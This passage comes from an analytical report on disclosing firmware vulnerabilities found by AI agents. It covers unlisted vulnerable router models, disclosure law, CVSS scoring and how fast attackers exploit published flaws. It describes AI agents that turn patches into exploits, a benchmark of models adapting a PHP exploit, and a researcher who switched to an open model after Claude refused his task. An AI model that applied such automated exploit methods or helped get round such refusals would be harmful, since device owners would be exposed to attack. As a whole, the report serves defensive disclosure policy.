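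The team took 26 exploits from a public collection, mostly for flaws from 2010 to 2019, and wrote 28 more for flaws from 2019 to 2025. It limited the new exploits to ones an average programmer could recreate in less than a day, to see what a reasonably skilled attacker could do with public information.

It then ran every exploit against every image, nearly 193,000 combinations in all. An exploit counted as a possible success if it ran a command on the emulated device, crashed a program or stopped the web page from responding.

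There were 3,708 possible successes. The exploit had run a command in 393 of them, which left little doubt. The other 3,315 were crashes or freezes that might have been unrelated to the flaw. The team inspected the 50 images with the most hits and excluded 27 that were running badly, which removed 979 results. It then compared each remaining crash with one on firmware known to have the flaw, and discarded 538 that did not match closely enough.

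That left 2,191 results, many of them for different firmware versions of the same model. The team counted each combination of model and exploit once, which gave 467 device-exploit pairs.

### What the makers had not announced

In 422 of the 467 pairs, the maker had not announced that the model had the flaw. A CVE record or a researcher's write-up named the model in 22 of these cases, but most owners would never look there.

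The 422 pairs involve 290 models. For 181 of those models, an exploit still worked on the latest firmware, so even owners who had installed every update were exposed.

| Maker | Exploits for its products | Models tested | Models with a flaw | Models with an unannounced flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asus | 5 | 161 | 110 | 110 |
| Belkin | 2 | 25 | 21 | 21 |
| D-Link | 17 | 96 | 62 | 44 |
| Linksys | 8 | 17 | 8 | 8 |
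| Netgear | 14 | 141 | 90 | 86 |
| Tenda | 4 | 30 | 8 | 8 |
| TP-Link | 2 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Trendnet | 2 | 62 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 54 | 566 | 312 | 290 |

These figures don't rank the makers by security. TP-Link's zero means little because the team had only two exploits for its products. The Asus row is more informative. The team had only five exploits for Asus products, yet 110 models had a flaw, which suggests that a few flaws recur across much of the company's range.

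To estimate how many of these devices people still use, the team searched ZoomEye, a search engine for internet-connected equipment, once a week for four weeks in April and May 2025. It found about 1.04 million units of the 181 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.84 to 1.24 million. By comparison, about 250,000 units matched the flaws that makers had announced.

An attacker could not necessarily break into all 1.04 million devices, because ZoomEye identifies a device's model but does not test it for the flaw. Some of the exploits also require a login. The team's software logged in automatically, but an attacker would need the owner's password. The team still considers its figure an underestimate, because ZoomEye misses most home devices, which aren't directly visible from the internet.

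### The Netgear flaw, model by model

The Netgear flaw from 2017 shows where models drop out of the process. The 15 affected models fall into four groups:

| Models | Who identified them | What Netgear did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The finder, Netgear and the team | Announced the flaw and released a patch |
| 6 | Netgear | Announced the flaw but released no patch, because support had ended |
| 3 | The finder | Said that two were safe and that one did not exist |
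| 5 | The team | Never mentioned them |

The disclosure therefore named ten of the 15 models, and Netgear patched one. Netgear rejected three of those ten, so a reader of its announcement would have learned of only seven vulnerable models. If Netgear was right about those three, the flaw affected 12 models, and 11 of them never got a patch.

An attacker could have identified the five unlisted models the way the team did, or tried the public exploit on Netgear devices found online. Netgear could have identified them more easily than the team or an attacker, because it had the source code and presumably the devices.

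### Why models go unlisted and unpatched

One reason is that makers do not always announce flaws that others have published. The team found 199 device-exploit pairs in at least one public source, and makers had announced only 107 of them. In June 2025, for instance, a researcher's account of a memory flaw in a D-Link router became public with a proof of concept. More than three months later, D-Link's website had no announcement or patch, and the team could see over 150,000 of the routers online.

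Code reuse can also carry a flaw from an old model into one that is still supported. Of the 54 exploits, 41 worked on at least one model that the maker no longer supported, and 13 of those also worked on a supported model. In four of the 13 cases, the disclosure covered an old model but not the supported one, as happened with the two Asus routers that shared much of their web-server code.

Finders also report the same flaw more than once without realising it. Two CVE records that appeared more than two years apart describe the same flaw in two D-Link routers. If anyone had searched for the shared code after the first report, owners of the other router might have learned of the flaw much sooner.

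Makers patched only about half of the flaws they did announce (54 of the 107 pairs). Of the 53 they left unpatched, 39 were in models past support. Makers can reasonably put newer products first, but the team found that the number of exploits affecting a model keeps rising after support ends, and that growth slows only after three or four years.

Old age doesn't explain everything, though. The paper counts 139 models that still had support when an exploit for them became public, and says that makers have neither announced nor patched the flaw in 109 of these. (It also gives 139 as a number of device-exploit pairs, so it may have mixed up the two.)

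D-Link announced a fixed version for one of its cameras, but the team could not find that version, and the exploit worked on the newest one available. This was the team's only example of a failed fix.

The paper can't show what happened inside the companies. A maker might have tested a device model and wrongly cleared it, known about the flaw and kept quiet, or never checked. The remedy depends on which of these is most common.

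Tay wants makers to phase out support gradually. In the university's article, Tay also advises owners to check whether their devices are still supported and, as a general rule, to replace them every four to five years. This would help, but owners first have to know there is a problem, and Tay points out that no warning appears when support runs out.

### How reliable the figures are

The team rechecked 60 of the 422 unannounced pairs by hand and found that 47 (78%) were genuine, although the paper reports 81.7%. If 78% of all 422 are genuine, the total is about 330, and allowing for sampling error, the range is roughly 290 to 370.

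Four of the 13 false positives could not be reproduced. In the other nine, the exploit crashed the program through a different flaw that nobody had reported for that device. The owners of those devices are hardly safer, but the results don't show whether the maker had overlooked the original flaw.

Other limits also make the count too low. The team tried only 54 exploits, most of them more than four years old, although thousands of router flaws are known. It could test only firmware that ran in the emulator, and it counted a flaw as unpatched only if it could exploit the latest version.

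The sample also covers only Linux-based routers and cameras from eight makers, so the 55% share of vulnerable models may not hold for other devices. The study gives strong evidence that makers' lists often omit affected models, but the ratio of four exposed devices to every announced one is much less certain.

The researchers tested only emulated firmware, and they were still reporting the unpatched flaws in supported models to makers when the paper came out. But they also promised to release all their data, from which attackers could learn which public exploit works on which unlisted model. They defend this by arguing that the exploits are already public and attackers may be using them.

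That is a good argument for naming models that are no longer supported, because no patch is coming and owners have no other way to find out. It is weaker for supported models, because a short delay could give the maker time to release a fix.

### What an evaluator should ask the maker

An evaluator that publishes an exploit for one router may also be giving attackers a way into models that nobody has listed. Tay compares this to a lock-picking video, whose viewers may recognise the lock on a neighbour's gate. The report to the maker should therefore ask:

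- Which other models contain the same code, including models past support and versions sold in other countries?
- Did the code come from a supplier, and if so, who else uses it?
- Did the maker test each model, compare the code, or rely on a product list?
- Which models will get a fix, and which will not?

Versions of a device sold in other countries are easy to overlook. D-Link ended support for the US version of one router in 2015 but was still supporting the Indian version ten years later.

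An evaluator can also do some of this checking itself. The study took 32 person-months just to assemble the firmware, exploits and public records, but running one proof of concept on the firmware of a few related models is a much smaller job. The evaluator should send the results to the maker as unconfirmed, since about a fifth of the study's results were wrong even after filtering.

When the evaluator publishes, it should say which models it tested and that others may also have the flaw. Otherwise readers may assume that only the tested models are affected. If the maker never says whether related models share the code, the evaluator should assume they are vulnerable when it decides whether to release the exploit.

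### How many makers accept reports

All of this assumes that the maker has a way to receive reports. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026) checked this for the IoT Security Foundation in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*. They chose makers of connected devices from retailers' best-seller lists around the world and looked for a disclosure policy on each maker's website.

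In 2025, 199 of the 491 makers surveyed (40.5%) had a way for researchers to report a flaw, up from 35.6% in 2024 and 9.7% in 2018. Only 136 (27.7%) also told researchers how long to expect to wait. Of the 68 makers new to the survey, 16 had a policy.

The survey counts every maker equally, however little it sells, but makers of popular products are more likely to have a policy. At six UK retailers, 86% of the makers behind the most prominent connected products had one. So did 81% of makers that mainly sell Wi-Fi and networking equipment, but only 33% of those that mainly sell security products. An evaluator will therefore probably find a contact for a well-known router but may not find one for a cheap security camera. On Walmart's website, the researchers found a vehicle tracker with no brand name. An evaluator would have to report a flaw in a device like that to a coordinator such as CERT/CC,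 which might not be able to find the maker either.

A published disclosure policy doesn't guarantee a reply. According to HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for makers, the exercise-bike company Peloton met recommended response times for only 11% of reports. Tefal's product manuals linked to a disclosure policy that no longer loaded.

A maker with a policy may still not check its other models. The survey rated six of the eight makers in the firmware study, and all six had a policy. They included Asus and Netgear, which had the most models with unannounced flaws. Some of those flaws may be older than the policies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

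### What UK and EU law requires

The UK's product security rules for consumer devices have applied since 29 April 2024, according to Jones, in *Cyber resilience reporting*. Panesar and colleagues write that makers must publish a disclosure policy and say when a finder can expect an acknowledgement and a resolution. Retailers must also ensure the products they stock comply. The 136 makers that gave timelines meet the survey's version of the disclosure requirement, though some of the others may not sell in the UK.

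The EU's rules, set out in *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, go further. The Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties begin on 11 December 2027. "Reporting" here means a maker informing the authorities, not a finder informing the maker.

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines. A maker that learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product must:

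1. send an early warning within 24 hours;
2. send a full notification within 72 hours;
3. send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available.

The maker files these reports through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They go to ENISA and to a national response team, which normally passes them to its counterparts wherever the product is sold. The national team can delay passing them on for security reasons, which helps to limit leaks.

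The maker also has to tell affected users. Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations* says the Commission thinks the maker can leave out technical details that would help attackers. Fines for breaking the reporting rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.

The reporting duties cover products already on the market, even those no longer supported. A maker that learns attackers are using an old exploit against a router it never listed must now warn the owners. That partly closes the gap that Tay and colleagues measured, but only after the attacks have started. The Act does not generally require the maker to fix the router. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* notes that the other duties apply to products sold before December 2027 only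 if the maker substantially modifies them.

An evaluator's discovery does not normally trigger the reporting duties. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that they apply only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the owner's permission. An agent that breaks into the evaluator's own camera does not meet that condition, and Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* confirms that a zero-day with no sign of malicious use does not by itself require a report. The evaluator also cannot report the flaw voluntarily through ENISA's website yet, because ENISA has left that for a later phase, according to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

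From December 2027, makers selling in the EU will also need a coordinated disclosure policy, under the provisions reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER II*. This should give evaluators a contact at many more companies, but it may be only a customer service address. Panesar and colleagues complain that a draft technical standard for the Act would allow such addresses, which have worked very badly for researchers in the past.

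The Act also sets a minimum support period of five years, or the product's expected life if that is shorter. Arizona State University says that network hardware often stays in service for six, eight or even ten years. A maker that offered only the minimum could leave a router that lasts ten years without updates for half that time. However, the Commission can set minimum periods for product types whose makers offer too little support.

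## How quickly attackers use what is published

Withholding the details of a flaw protects a device's owners only until attackers work out those details. Attackers now have capable models too, so this may not take long. Counts of real attacks give some idea of the danger, but individual cases and a test by the security company Hacktron are better evidence of how fast an attacker could move.

### What Google counted

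Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares the flaws that became public with those that attackers used. New CVE records rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in that period, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

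That percentage makes publication look fairly safe, but it is a poor guide to any particular flaw, because most published flaws are minor. Google rated only about 3% of them high-risk, as ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (2026) reports, yet high-risk flaws accounted for 75 of the 141 that attackers exploited between January and August. By a rough calculation, attackers used about 4% of the high-risk flaws. (This would be too high if Google raises a flaw's rating once attackers start using it.)

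The percentage can also fall while the danger grows, because the number of published flaws is rising fast. Attackers exploited about 18 flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11, so N-days rose from roughly 2.5 to seven. Google's analysts suggest that attackers may find it easier to have models study patches, announcements and proofs of concept than to look for new flaws. If so, what finders publish still matters a good deal.

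Hacktron's AI agent found one of the exploited flaws, which was in BeyondTrust's remote-support products and let an outsider run commands without logging in. One group of attackers used it within four days of publication, and five more within seven. Google calls such cases an early indicator and not yet an established trend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

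Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI found would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google attributes much of the difference to researchers aiming their agents at important systems. Evaluators who test phones and routers also target important systems, so attackers may be more interested in their findings than in the average CVE.

### What the counts leave out

Google can count an attack only if somebody notices it and traces it to a flaw. A company may call in investigators after a break-in, but the owner of a hijacked camera may never know. Edge and security appliances, which sit between a network and the internet, accounted for 14% of the exploited flaws. That figure probably reflects attacks on business equipment more than attacks on home routers.

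The data also undercount flaws found by AI. CVE records have no standard label for them, and cloud companies often fix such flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number. So nobody can use these figures to work out how often attackers exploit the flaws that agents find.

Google's zero-day count doesn't show how many flaws attackers discover for themselves either. In its review of 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was public. If a finder publishes an unpatched router flaw at the deadline and attackers use it the next day, it counts as a zero-day, even though the attackers learned of it from the finder.

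The biggest gap in these figures is that they don't compare flaws by whether finders published or withheld the details. The low rate of exploitation might mean that attackers ignore most of what they read, or that withholding details prevents attacks.

Keeping a flaw secret does not protect against attackers who can find it themselves. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the small rise in zero-days has two possible explanations: models may not yet be good enough to find many important new flaws, or attackers may be finding them and hiding the fact. He thinks the second is less likely. However, in May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, though Google may have prevented this.

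### Finding the same flaw twice

In April 2026, Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop complete purchases without paying. He was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Given that so many honest people had found the flaw, he asks how many others had found it and kept quiet.

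We can't tell from this case how often rediscovery happens. Anyone can visit an online shop, and this flaw may have been easy to find. Someone who is the only person to report a flaw also has no rediscovery to describe. Even the rise in duplicate reports at Google may partly reflect an increase in reports overall.

The PHP flaws of October 2026 are better evidence because they were much harder to exploit. A researcher at Calif found a way to exploit one of them on 11 August. Wiz, another security company, independently found the first of the two on 19 August and reported both five days later, according to the timeline in Willison (2026). Both companies used GPT-5.6 Sol, which may help explain the timing, since researchers who give the same model similar tasks are presumably more likely to find the same flaws.

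In late April 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim found "Dirty Frag", two linked flaws in Linux that let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. Kim agreed a five-day embargo with the organisations that distribute Linux, but someone else published details within hours, before any of them had a patch ready (Infosecurity Magazine, *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*). *Another Universal Linux Local Privilege Escalation (LPE) Vulnerability* (Tok, 2026) describes that person as an unrelated third party. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

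The Decoder treats this as independent discovery, but Kim had already submitted fixes in public, so the third party may have worked backwards from those. Copy Fail, a similar Linux flaw, had also come out about a week earlier and probably led people to look in the same area. This embargo was therefore weaker from the start than one on a flaw known only to a finder and a router maker. Still, the attacks Microsoft confirmed came after the details were out, which is a reason to value secrecy while it lasts.

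### From a patch to an attack

Anand's other experiment was on React, a widely used tool for building websites. After its developers released several security fixes, he compared the old and new code with a language model's help and had a working exploit in 30 minutes. He says this used to take skilled people days or weeks. But his exploit only made a test site stop responding, which is usually easier than taking control of it, and he could read the source code.

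In November 2026 Google described a system called exploit_agent, which it found on a server left open to the internet. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the system compares popular web applications before and after a patch to look for the flaw, then writes and runs an exploit. Google says this is the first time it has seen attackers automate the whole process "without a human in the loop". The server also held data stolen from victims, although this doesn't prove that the agent stole it.

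A patch helps such a system because it leaves much less to read. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that someone looking for a zero-day has to search a whole program, while someone studying a patch can concentrate on the changed lines.

People still run some of the campaigns that quickly exploit published flaws. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports that attackers, probably using a language model, targeted hundreds of organisations through two flaws in the print-management software PaperCut. The campaign began four days after the flaws became known.

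Attackers' speed matters less if owners also respond quickly. When a severe React flaw became public in December 2025, attacks began within hours, but the number of vulnerable internet addresses fell from 77,664 to 28,964 in two days, according to Shadowserver Foundation figures in The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025). Home routers without automatic updates are very unlikely to be fixed that quickly.

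### What happened after the PHP leak

The PHP embargo began to break down on the afternoon of 20 October 2026, when the two CVE numbers started circulating online with the wrong release time and severity score, but without technical details. That evening, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. It deleted the video, but copies spread. The PHP Foundation, in a statement quoted by Willison, says the video revealed limited details and helped others develop exploits faster.

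The patch came out about 18 hours after the video, so their effects are hard to separate. Even so, evaluators should not assume that a video that shows no code is harmless.

Hundreds of supposed proofs of concept appeared after the patch. They did not work, but defenders had to spend time checking them. By 26 October, according to Hacktron, there had been plenty of scanning and many attempted attacks, but no convincing public evidence of mass exploitation. One researcher had recorded successful attacks on his honeypots, decoy systems meant to attract intruders. This was only five days after the patch, and quiet attacks could take longer to be discovered.

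### Hacktron's test

Hacktron wondered whether attackers were struggling because they lacked the best models. It gave five models a working exploit for one PHP set-up and asked them to adapt it to another. Each model had its own isolated copy of a realistic website and had to retrieve a secret file from it.

| Model | Type | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Frontier | Succeeded | 3 h 28 min | $100 |
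| GPT-5.6 Sol | Frontier | Succeeded | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
| GLM 5.3 | Open | Worked on a local copy only | Over 20 h | $26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | Failed at the first step | Over 20 h | $4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | Failed at the first step | Over 18 h | $120 |

"Frontier" here means the most capable commercial models, whose makers control and monitor access. Anyone can download an open model and run it without supervision. Hacktron argues that attackers mostly have to use open models, and that this may partly explain why they have not exploited the PHP flaws more widely. It also cites the difficulty of making money from stolen data and the risk of prison.

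The test shows that a detailed public account and even a working exploit don't always let an attacker with an open model break into a new target. But it involved one target, and Hacktron lists one result per model. GLM 5.3 came close enough that another attempt might have succeeded. The test also provides little evidence about simpler flaws, and Hacktron considers open models very good at finding and exploiting common flaws in websites.

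Attackers may also have access to frontier models. The exploit_agent system was connected to several of them, and Help Net Security reports that criminals resell access to stolen AI accounts. The gap between open and frontier models may be closing too. In a test by Anthropic, quoted by Willison, GLM-5.3 took full control of a target program in 4% of trials and Claude Mythos Preview in 6%. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, never did. These are small differences on 100 tasks, but Anthropic had presented Mythos Preview only about five months earlier. A lead of a few months could protect a website that is patched within a week, but it does little for a router that will stay in use, unpatched, for another five years.

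Router exploits are also easier to reuse. PHP servers vary so much that attackers have to adapt the exploit to each kind of set-up, and many cannot do this. Routers of the same model running the same firmware are nearly identical, so an exploit that works on one will often work on thousands of others. An evaluator that publishes a router exploit may save attackers even the work that Hacktron's open models could not do.

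### Does a patch give the flaw away?

Project Zero assumes that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as the patch is out. This seems close to the truth for open-source software. Willison describes a case in which developers of the OCaml programming language shared a patch for discussion, and within about ten minutes somebody was probing one of their websites for that type of flaw.

Device firmware is harder to compare. Makers usually release compiled programs without the source code, and some encrypt them. An attacker may have to decrypt two versions and then find the security fix among many unrelated changes. Encryption is not a dependable obstacle, since Claude decrypted SonicWall's firmware with some help. Neither Anand's experiment nor exploit_agent shows how long the whole process takes on a closed device, but an estimate of zero days is probably too pessimistic for many such devices.

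Delaying publication of a flaw's details helps mainly the owners who update in the meantime. Suppose 100,000 routers have a flaw and attackers need 20 days to work it out from the patch. If the maker installs updates automatically and reaches 90% of the routers in that time, 10,000 remain exposed. If owners have to update by hand and only 10% of the remaining unpatched routers are updated each month, about 93,000 are still exposed after 20 days. Both groups are safer for those 20 days, but once attackers have the details, withholding them for another month does little for either group.

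The upstream patch gap that Willis describes can put router owners at greater risk, because a supplier that works in public may reveal the flaw to attackers through its patch before owners have an update to install. Project Zero's assumption is reasonable in that situation, but publishing a full exploit for the router would still save attackers work and leave owners more exposed.

A router that is past support may never get a patch, so attackers have no fixed version to compare with the flawed one. Withholding details can therefore protect the router for longer, unless the maker patches a newer model that shares the same code. That patch could reveal the flaw in the old router, whose owners may not know they have it.

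### Should flaws found by AI have an embargo at all?

In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who helps run open-source projects, wrote on the oss-security mailing list that a flood of reports from people using language models tempted him to assume that others could easily find any flaw reported this way, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws. His message appears in a reply by Walton (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*.

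He also worried that AI services train on what their users type, and that a model might later reveal an embargoed flaw to someone else. He suggested that developers avoid using such services to write patches or announcements during an embargo. An evaluator that tests a device with another company's model faces the same risk, and should check whether that company keeps the test records or trains on them.

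Stanley was thinking aloud, and his assumption goes beyond the evidence. Anand's shop flaw and the PHP flaws show that rediscovery can be quick, but other findings are less repeatable, including most of those from MacDonald and colleagues' repeated scans of chip firmware.

The assumption is even weaker for many devices. Anyone can download an open-source program, but someone attacking a router has to get its firmware or buy one. An evaluator's agent may also have had source code, special equipment or expert help. If the agent needed this help to find a flaw, an attacker with the same model might not find it. If the agent found the flaw in minutes using only the public firmware, the evaluator should assume that others can too.

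Even an embargo that leaks can be worth having if the maker is close to releasing a fix. Project Zero, which has done more than most to shorten embargoes, still sees some short-term value in secrecy, according to Help Net Security. If the maker has refused to fix the device, waiting keeps its owners uninformed without bringing a patch any closer. That is a good reason to warn them sooner, but it doesn't by itself justify publishing the exploit.

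### How much a hint gives away

In the proposal that includes its five-stage plan, OpenAI warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", according to Help Net Security. This seems to conflict with Hacktron's result, in which three models failed despite having a working exploit. The type of flaw explains part of the difference. A missing password check may take no further skill to exploit once someone knows where to look, whereas the PHP flaws remained difficult even with instructions.

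Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain OCaml, tested how far his own agents could get with a hint and found that even a slight one could be enough. When Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model. The probes of the OCaml website are weaker evidence for OpenAI's warning, because whoever sent them could have read the patch itself.

For a device flaw, the product's name and the affected feature may be the hints most useful to an attacker, as CERT/CC's advice against teasing suggests. Encrypted firmware would slow an attacker's search for a flaw in a router's login page, but anyone who owns the router can still test the page without decrypting the firmware.

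Evaluators can keep the product's name private while the maker prepares a fix. If no fix is coming, they can't warn owners without naming the product, so any warning gives attackers at least that hint. How much the hint helps depends on the flaw. An attacker might find a default password the same afternoon, but could spend months looking for a flaw that needs several difficult steps.

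## How to report severity and difficulty without the exploit

An evaluator that keeps an exploit private can still tell the public how much harm the flaw allows and roughly how hard the agent had to work. The security industry has a common scale for severity but none for difficulty, so evaluators have to give several imperfect measures of difficulty and explain them.

### How CVSS turns a flaw into a number

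The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security response teams, maintains it. Version 4 came out in November 2023, but it is easier to see where a version 3.1 score comes from, because anyone can work it out by hand.

Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*, an analyst calculates the base score by answering eight questions. Four cover how the attack is carried out: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and whether a user has to do something. Three cover the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, which roughly means reading data, changing it and stopping the device from working. The last is whether the damage extends to a system under separate security control.

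Each answer has a fixed value. If the damage stays within one system, the calculation is:

- impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*) × (1 − *I*) × (1 − *A*)]
- exploitability = 8.22 × *V* × *X* × *P* × *U*
- score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

(If the impact is zero, so is the score.)

Suppose a flaw gives an attacker full control of a router. The attack is simple and needs no privileges and no action by the owner. *C*, *I* and *A* are each 0.56, the value for high damage, so the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87. If the attack works over the internet, the exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The total is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8.

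If the attacker has to be closer, only *V* changes:

| Where the attacker has to be | *V* | Exploitability | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on the internet | 0.85 | 3.89 | 9.8 | Critical |
| On the same network | 0.62 | 2.84 | 8.8 | High |
| Touching the device | 0.20 | 0.91 | 6.8 | Medium |

The router's owner suffers the same damage in all three cases. FIRST scores the remote attack higher because more people are in a position to carry it out.

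The decimal place makes CVSS look more precise than it is. FIRST's working group sorted real flaws into low, medium, high and critical, then adjusted the formula to fit those ratings, accepting errors of up to half a point. NIST (2022), the US standards agency, notes that there was no ground truth for checking the scores, so the equations represent the maintainers' expert opinion.

Analysts can also answer the questions differently. NVD, the US National Vulnerability Database, gives the example of a 2023 flaw that requires physical access. The organisation that issued the CVE number judged the attack complex and the damage total, with effects on other systems. NVD's analysts judged the attack simple and found only a loss of confidentiality. Under the version 3.1 equations, the first set of answers scores 7.1 (high) and the second 4.6 (medium).

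For this reason, FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to also publish the answers behind it, as a line of codes called a vector string. The string for the router flaw that works over the internet is CVSS:3.1/AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H. Readers who disagree with an answer can change it and recalculate the score. The string reveals very little to attackers if the evaluator has not named the product, and it includes the factors that Garrity found missing from Anthropic's severity ratings.

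### Why a default password can outscore a hard attack

If anyone on the internet can log in to a device as its administrator with the factory password and take full control, the flaw scores 9.8. This score assumes the attack needs no privileges, which is usually how FIRST's guidance treats a password built into a product. CVSS version 4 extends this to default passwords that owners have not changed. A flaw that lets a specialist take full control by opening the same device and getting past several protections scores 6.8 if the attack works every time, or 6.4 if its complexity is high.

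This is a reasonable guide to severity, since far more people can type a password than can take a device apart, but it is a poor guide to what an agent achieved. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker already knows about the flaw, so two months of searching don't affect the score. An attack that works reliably also has low complexity, however much expertise went into it. High complexity lowers the score, for example from 9.8 to 8.1 for a flaw that gives an attacker full control of a device over the internet. An evaluator that ranked an agent's findings by CVSS would therefore give the most credit to some of the easiest ones.

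The pattern is similar for office equipment. The security company NCC Group tested eight devices for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and found 50 issues, according to DSIT's *Enterprise Connected Device Vulnerability Assessment* (2024). The only critical issue was that a storage device did not make its buyer change the default administrator password. NCC Group gave a medium rating to several weaknesses that let someone with physical access take over a device.

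Physical attacks did not always rate low, though. Most of the devices did not properly check their own start-up software. NCC Group rated this weakness medium in a camera and a storage device but high in a meeting room panel, probably because such panels hang in corridors, where a visitor could tamper with one in a few minutes. A CVSS base score leaves out the device's location, so an evaluator should describe it in words.

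### What version 4 changes

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) splits the old complexity metric into whether the attacker has to get around a security protection and whether the attack depends on circumstances such as precise timing. This gives readers a slightly better idea of how the attack works, but complexity still excludes the time and number of attempts an attacker needs.

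Version 4 also rates damage to the flawed system separately from damage to other systems, which suits a router because an intruder can use it to reach everything else in the home. It replaces the formula with a table of scores. To build the table, FIRST sorted about 15 million combinations of answers into 270 groups and had experts compare the groups, so the scores still depend on expert opinion.

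The change that matters most for disclosure is a clearer question about whether attackers have what they need. The score assumes the worst by default. An organisation can lower it if it knows of no attacks, no public proof of concept and no tools that make the flaw easier to exploit. An evaluator that publishes its proof of concept takes that reduction away. (Version 3.1 has a similar optional adjustment, which lowers a 9.8 to 9.0 when no exploit code is available.)

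CVSS version 4 adds optional answers that do not affect the score. They cover whether an attack could injure someone, whether an attacker can automate it against many targets, and how much work owners must do in response, which is rated "high" when the only remedy is to replace the hardware. These answers are well worth giving for devices. When version 3.1 appeared, SecurityWeek reported that specialists in healthcare and industrial systems had long found CVSS scores misleading because they left out factors specific to those fields.

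### Measures of difficulty

NCC Group suggests that security standards should include an estimate of the time, effort and resources an attacker would need to break into a device. Evaluators of AI agents can report much of this information without describing the attack, although any of these measures can mislead.

Readers need to know what access and materials the agent started with. An agent that begins on the internet with only the maker's public firmware faces a harder task than one that already controls an app on the device and has its source code. The evaluator should list everything it supplied, including tools and notes, because a short description can leave out important help. "No source code" was true of Bishop Fox's firewall test, but the agent had access to unlocked files from another version that contained what it needed.

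Human help is harder to measure. The evaluator can count the messages people sent, as Schlarp did, but one good hint may matter more than fifty messages telling the agent to continue. Counting technical hints separately from routine work, such as restarting the device, is more useful. The evaluator should also report the hours people spent preparing the device, which are easy to forget because they come before the run.

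Reporting the number of runs and successes lets readers judge whether the agent was lucky. If it succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, its observed success rate is 30%, but ten runs are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a range from a small sample, gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 60%. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the interval would narrow to about 22% to 40%.

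These intervals assume that the runs are independent and done under the same conditions. They don't apply if the evaluator improved the instructions after the first few failures, left out runs that crashed, or stopped as soon as it had a success to report. A low success rate can also make a device look safer than it is, because an attacker can try again. An attacker who makes ten attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once if the true rate is 30%, and a 69% chance even if it is 11%.

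Reported time and cost should include failed runs. If ten runs cost $600 and three succeed, each success costs $200, although a report could truthfully say that a successful run cost $60. These figures go out of date quickly as models become cheaper and faster. An agent's hours are also hard to interpret, since it may spend most of them waiting for a device to restart, or run many copies of itself at once.

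A comparison with human experts makes the result easier to understand. Ideally, the evaluator gives several specialists the same device, materials and goal, and reports how long each one takes. If a specialist gives up after 40 hours, the evaluator should report that attempt as "more than 40 hours", because leaving out failures makes the task look easier for people than it was. In practice, an evaluator may be able to afford only one specialist, and the result can shift a great deal if that person knows little about that kind of device or has heard that a flaw exists.

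The length of an exploit chain can mislead as a measure of difficulty, because combining three simple flaws may take less skill than exploiting one subtle flaw. Teams also count flaws differently, and one may treat a missing protection as a separate flaw while another treats it as part of the background. The evaluator should say what it counted and whether the agent found all the flaws itself.

Finally, finding a flaw is more impressive in a product that many experts have searched than in one nobody has examined, so Irregular includes earlier scrutiny in its difficulty bands. Evaluators can report how long the product has been on sale and whether anyone has tested it before. But a recent update may have introduced the flaw, in which case earlier testing is irrelevant. A long list of past flaws is also ambiguous, because either thorough searching or bad code could explain it.

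Reporting the time spent testing also helps readers interpret the number of issues found. NCC Group spent 12 days on each device, or 96 days in all, and found an average of one issue every two days. It worked without source code, spent part of that time getting the firmware, and expects that it would have found more flaws with more time. A reader who didn't know that testing took 12 days per device could easily mistake the four issues in the high-end camera for a complete list.

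### Which details to release, and when

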